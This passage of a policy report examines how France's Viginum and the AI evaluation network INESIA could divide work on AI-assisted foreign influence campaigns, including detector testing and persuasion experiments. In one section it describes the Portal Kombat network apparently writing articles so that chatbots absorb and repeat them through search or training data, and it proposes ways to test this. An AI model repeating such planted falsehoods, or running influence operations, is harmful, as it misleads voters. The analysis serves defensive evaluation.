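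When the threshold for flagging a channel was low enough to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also flagged about 17% of ordinary channels. It flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state media tend to resemble each other. Such uneven errors would be a serious problem for a government service that is supposed to stay out of domestic politics.

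A campaign of ten channels that post once a day may be too small to count as massive under the French decree. A thousand accounts posting at the same rate could well qualify, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test a campaign that large.

Ordinary people's use of AI may also make matching by meaning harder. When the researchers replaced the real channels with simulated ones, all written by one AI model, the ordinary channels became about 40 times more alike and every detector failed. This test exaggerates the problem, since real people use different models and many write their own posts.

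*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) recommends looking for shared phrases, hashtags and web domains, which can persist when the full text changes. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) advises combining shared content with posting times, interactions and connections between accounts. In the Venezuelan case, for example, the 17 accounts that defended Saab were all created between 4 and 9 May 2021, had no profile description and posted during the same hours. Viginum's analysts can also compare domain registrations and servers, as they do when they follow an information manipulation set. A language model can produce a thousand versions of a message in minutes, but new domains cost money and convincing accounts take time to build, so operators have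 a reason to reuse them. Investigators can then connect campaigns that share domains or accounts.

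## INESIA's remit and where Viginum's work meets it

Viginum's Datalab uses AI to investigate campaigns, while INESIA, the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, is responsible for testing AI systems. The French government announced it on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. The SGDSN steers INESIA jointly with the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business.

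### A network of four bodies

The government formed INESIA by bringing existing bodies together, without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). INESIA is therefore closer to a network than an agency, and its members presumably keep their own staff and legal powers.

INESIA has four members. ANSSI is the SGDSN's cybersecurity agency, and Inria is the national research institute for computer science. PEReN gives technical help to the authorities that regulate online platforms. LNE is the national laboratory for measurement and testing. At INESIA's launch, LNE (2025) reported more than 15 years' experience of measuring AI and over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics.

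LNE lists INESIA's three missions as evaluating models' reliability and performance, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Rimon Law's *The AI Race*, a law firm's commentary on the summit, instead includes the analysis of systemic risks to national security. Those risks could include a model's use in an influence campaign, whereas "securing" a model could mean only protecting it from theft or tampering. The economy ministry also named information, along with medicine, education and industry, as a sensitive sector where AI use needs a framework. INESIA's remit could therefore include work on manipulation, although neither LNE nor Campus France listed it as a task.

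Viginum was not one of INESIA's four founding members, and it still appears to be outside the network. The *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l’information d’origine étrangère*, the French government's 2026–2030 plan against foreign information manipulation, describes INESIA's contribution as research and evaluation and Viginum's as operational expertise. This suggests that Viginum is more a partner than a member. The plan also lists the two separately, but that is weak evidence, because the same sentence lists PEReN, Inria and LNE separately from INESIA even though they are members.

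Inria has since started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports. France 2030, the state investment plan that also supports INESIA, funds the programme. The results will probably be useful to INESIA, but Inria is running the programme as part of its own role coordinating digital research.

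INESIA made its first work public on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented this as part of France's effort to have influence in AI safety despite being far behind the United States and China in building AI models.

### Studying campaigns and testing models

Viginum studies how people interfere in public debate, while INESIA studies the capabilities and reliability of AI systems. If a video with a cloned voice appeared before an election, Viginum's analysts would trace who posted and spread it. An evaluator at INESIA would want to know which voice tools will imitate a politician on request, and how often their safeguards block such requests.

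To judge the risk to an election, officials need to know whether a model adds to what operators could already do and whether operators are likely to use it. Viginum may establish that an operator used AI without learning which model, or whether the operator could have managed without one. A laboratory may show that a model can write a thousand convincing comments, but this does not mean that anyone is using it to do so.

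The methods differ too. Evaluators can repeat a test with one condition changed to see its effect, while Viginum's analysts have to work from whatever traces an operation leaves, which its operators try to hide.

### Chatbots that cite Portal Kombat

The two jobs come closest in the case of Portal Kombat, whose pro-Russian sites have very few human readers. Some researchers suspect that the operators now write the articles in the hope that chatbots will pick them up and repeat them.

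An article can get into a chatbot's answer because the developer trained the model on it or because the chatbot found it through a web search. The French government is concerned about training, and warns that manipulation operations could alter AI models while developers are still building them. It is easier to show that an article came from a search, because the chatbot often links to the page. Articles found this way are also easier to block, since a company can exclude a site from its searches without retraining the model.

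A tester can ask a model the same question with web search on and then off. If a false claim disappears when search is off, it probably came from the search results. If the claim remains, the model may have learned it in training, but not necessarily from Portal Kombat. The network mostly copies other sources, so the training data may already have contained the same claim several times.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network's sites in 8%. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly when asked about obscure claims that reliable outlets have not covered, which would make the problem more a lack of good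 information than successful manipulation.

The choice of questions could explain much of the gap. A hypothetical chatbot that repeats a falsehood in 40% of its answers about obscure claims and 1% of its other answers would fail about 32% of the questions on a test where 80% are obscure, but about 5% on a test where 10% are. Both figures would be correct, but we couldn't infer from either how often ordinary users see a false answer, because that depends on what they ask. Developers have also replaced the models used in both tests, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

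Companies and academics carried out these tests. Viginum is well placed to investigate the network, but less well placed to measure its effect on chatbots. The decree on data collection covers public content on listed platforms, and a chatbot's answer to one person is not a public post. Measuring the effect means asking chatbots the questions many times, in several languages, and recording the answers. PEReN or LNE could do that under INESIA's mission of evaluating reliability.

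Viginum could make such a test much better by passing on the addresses and stories of new sites as soon as its analysts spotted them. Evaluators could then question the chatbots before the network had spread a story widely, and again some weeks later. A rise in false answers between the two rounds would be better evidence of the network's influence than a single test afterwards, especially if the evaluators also asked about similar stories that the network had not picked up.

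### Testing detectors of synthetic content

Detectors fall more clearly within INESIA's remit. A program that judges whether AI produced an image is an AI system, and INESIA's first mission is to evaluate how well such systems perform. PEReN, a member of INESIA, already works with Viginum on detection through their project for a public "meta-detector", even if the project is not formally INESIA's.

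LNE could add independent testing. Developers tend to adjust a detector until it does well on the examples they have, so its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping its test examples secret and publishing only the results. LNE could also report false alarms separately for short French posts, compressed videos and recordings of telephone calls, so journalists would know when a detector was worth using.

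Ideally, the examples would come from real campaigns, and the laboratory would need Viginum's help with this. But Viginum can keep personal data for only four months, so it cannot simply hand over a permanent collection of posts and accounts. It could instead describe what operators do to their material, such as cropping it, adding subtitles or passing it through several platforms, and the laboratory could do the same to content made for the test. The laboratory would also have to keep adding content from new models.

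Safety institutes in other countries have included synthetic content in their work. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Programme de recherche sur les risques liés au contenu synthétique* (2025), also published by Australia's industry ministry, is a research agenda on the subject. Adding work on detectors to INESIA's programme would therefore not be unusual.

### Testing models for persuasion and automation

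A model could help an influence campaign by changing people's minds or by doing work the operators would otherwise do themselves, and these abilities need different tests.

Researchers test how persuasive a model is by asking people for their opinion on an issue, having some of them talk to the model while it argues for one side, and comparing their later opinions with those of a control group. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, did this in 2025 with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

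Such experiments probably overstate what the same model could achieve in a real campaign. The participants had agreed to hold a conversation, while most people scroll past a propaganda post or never see it. The experiments are still valuable because view counts are weak evidence of a campaign's effects. Hostile actors keep repeating and adapting their campaigns, and the French government infers from this that the campaigns work. But a contractor paid to produce posts has a reason to continue whether or not the posts persuade anyone.

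Evaluators could test automation by putting an AI agent in a closed simulation of a social network and telling it to spread a story. They would record how many steps it completed without help, what it cost, and how long its accounts lasted before moderators removed them. They would also need to compare the agent with a small human team using ordinary software, because the agent's success alone would not show that AI had made the operators more capable.

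Viginum could tell the evaluators which steps of an influence campaign matter. According to the government, the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind some pro-Kremlin operations, uses AI mainly to spread content and protect its bots. A test of article writing alone would miss these uses, as well as the recruitment of actors and the payment of influencers, which were very important to Storm-1516.

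The UK example shows that a state safety institute can take on persuasion research. In France, ANSSI could contribute its knowledge of attackers' infrastructure, and Inria could design experiments with social scientists. The government has made the whole group of bodies, including Viginum, responsible for independent risk assessments, but it did not decide in the strategy which of them should test persuasion or automation.

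### What the national strategy assigns

The government adopted the strategy in February 2026, and the SGDSN coordinates the work under the Prime Minister's authority. The strategy has four pillars and 15 objectives. The second pillar concerns online platforms and generative AI services.

Its seventh objective deals directly with the risks of AI in information manipulation. The government wants a national capacity to assess these risks, drawing on INESIA's research and evaluation, the technical expertise of PEReN, Inria and LNE, and Viginum's experience of operations. Viginum's Datalab is to become a centre of excellence on AI and information manipulation. The objective includes no date for this and no description of how the centre and INESIA would share findings.

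Together, the bodies are to supply ready-made tools to fact-checkers, media, NGOs and researchers, and to help public authorities prepare rules or technical responses. They are also to give Arcom more support with moderation and checking algorithms under the Digital Services Act. This work makes the division between studying campaigns and testing systems less clear. A centre inside Viginum could easily end up testing chatbots or detectors itself, and PEReN already does technical work for regulators. Some overlap would be useful because two teams might catch each other's mistakes, but Viginum has few specialists.

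The government justifies this objective partly by citing a scientific consensus that generative models make manipulation easier and help people carry it out on a large scale. The evidence on costs supports this. The government goes further when it writes that AI permits manipulation that is difficult to detect and unprecedented in scale, whereas Viginum's own 2025 conclusion was more cautious.

The pillar also covers how the authorities can act on such findings. The government intends to set up a permanent forum where platforms and AI providers share information with public authorities, researchers and fact-checkers. The forum would be modelled on Arcom's observatory on online hate, but the strategy leaves open which authority would run it. The government also wants European rules that would let national authorities require platforms and AI services to take specific measures during elections,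 such as changing recommendation systems.

That is difficult because EU law generally lets only the country where a company is established impose extra obligations on it. The government argues that other countries may sometimes act, citing a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by Google Ireland. Those countries would have to target a specific provider, show that the measure was necessary and proportionate, and first ask the provider's home country to act. These steps could take longer than an election campaign.

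A planned public register may be more immediately useful against Portal Kombat. It would list sites and channels that plainly serve foreign interference operations, based on assessments by journalists, researchers, independent organisations and state bodies such as Viginum. Anyone could download it in machine-readable form. The government intends it mainly for the advertising industry, but AI companies could also use it to keep those sites out of training data and search results. They would need to check it carefully, because a mistaken entry could remove a legitimate publication from many chatbots at once.

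Under the strategy, Viginum's training academy is to be fully in place by 2027 and will also help foreign partners that want a service like Viginum.

### Arguments over the SGDSN's role

The main advantage of a shared parent is that INESIA can use Viginum's findings to design its tests. Without them, evaluators might spend months on a form of misuse that doesn't interest operators. Some of the evidence is also too sensitive to publish during an investigation, and the SGDSN is used to handling secrets and coordinating ministries. INESIA could also help Viginum. If its members found that a new model could manage hundreds of accounts unaided, Viginum would know what to look for.

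Belonging to the same parent organisation makes these exchanges easier, but it does not guarantee them and is not required. Viginum already works with PEReN, which is not part of the SGDSN. Staff time may matter more. In an Assemblée nationale *Rapport d'information*, deputies argued that the bodies that detect and analyse threats involving AI need more support.

The SGDSN's closeness to the executive is a serious objection. It serves the Prime Minister, whose government may be fighting an election when Viginum reports on an influence campaign or INESIA tests how chatbots answer political questions. Even if every finding were correct, officials could choose which to publish and when. The government acknowledges part of the problem in its strategy, where it says that its actions can increase the distrust they are meant to reduce if people do not understand the state's aims and limits in this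 area.

Its reply is that the policy targets foreign manipulation techniques and gives the state no mandate to judge domestic debate. That is fairly convincing for Viginum, which has a legal definition to follow and an ethics committee with access to its work. It is less convincing for tests of chatbots, because an evaluator who decides that an answer about pensions or immigration is unreliable is judging political content, even if no foreign actor is involved. INESIA could reduce this risk by testing clear factual claims and by publishing its questions and scoring rules before an election so that outsiders could repeat the work, though it would have to withhold some questions to stop developers from preparing their models for the test.

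The objection is weaker because the security secretariat shares the steering of INESIA with the DGE. But the DGE also promotes French business, including AI companies, and might not welcome a damaging report on one of them. LNE and Inria have reason to resist pressure from either body, because their scientific reputations are at stake.

Another objection is that INESIA, as a network without its own legal structure, cannot do much with a bad result. It has no evident power to make a company hand over a model or withdraw one. Those powers belong to regulators. DGCCRF and DGE's *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act* (2025), a draft scheme for enforcing the EU's AI Act in France, would have Arcom and the data protection authority CNIL supervise high-risk AI systems that affect democratic processes. ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical support.

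Separating testing from enforcement has some advantages. Companies may be more willing to give evaluators early access if the evaluators cannot fine them, and scientists can admit uncertainty more freely than a regulator preparing a case. But when access is voluntary, companies can refuse, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. Regulators would then have to use their own powers to get the information.

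When nobody runs a test, it may also be hard to tell who should have run it. Viginum could reasonably think chatbot answers are INESIA's responsibility, while INESIA's members could think Portal Kombat is Viginum's. The SGDSN oversees Viginum and helps steer INESIA, so it could settle this by naming a lead for each task and publishing the list.
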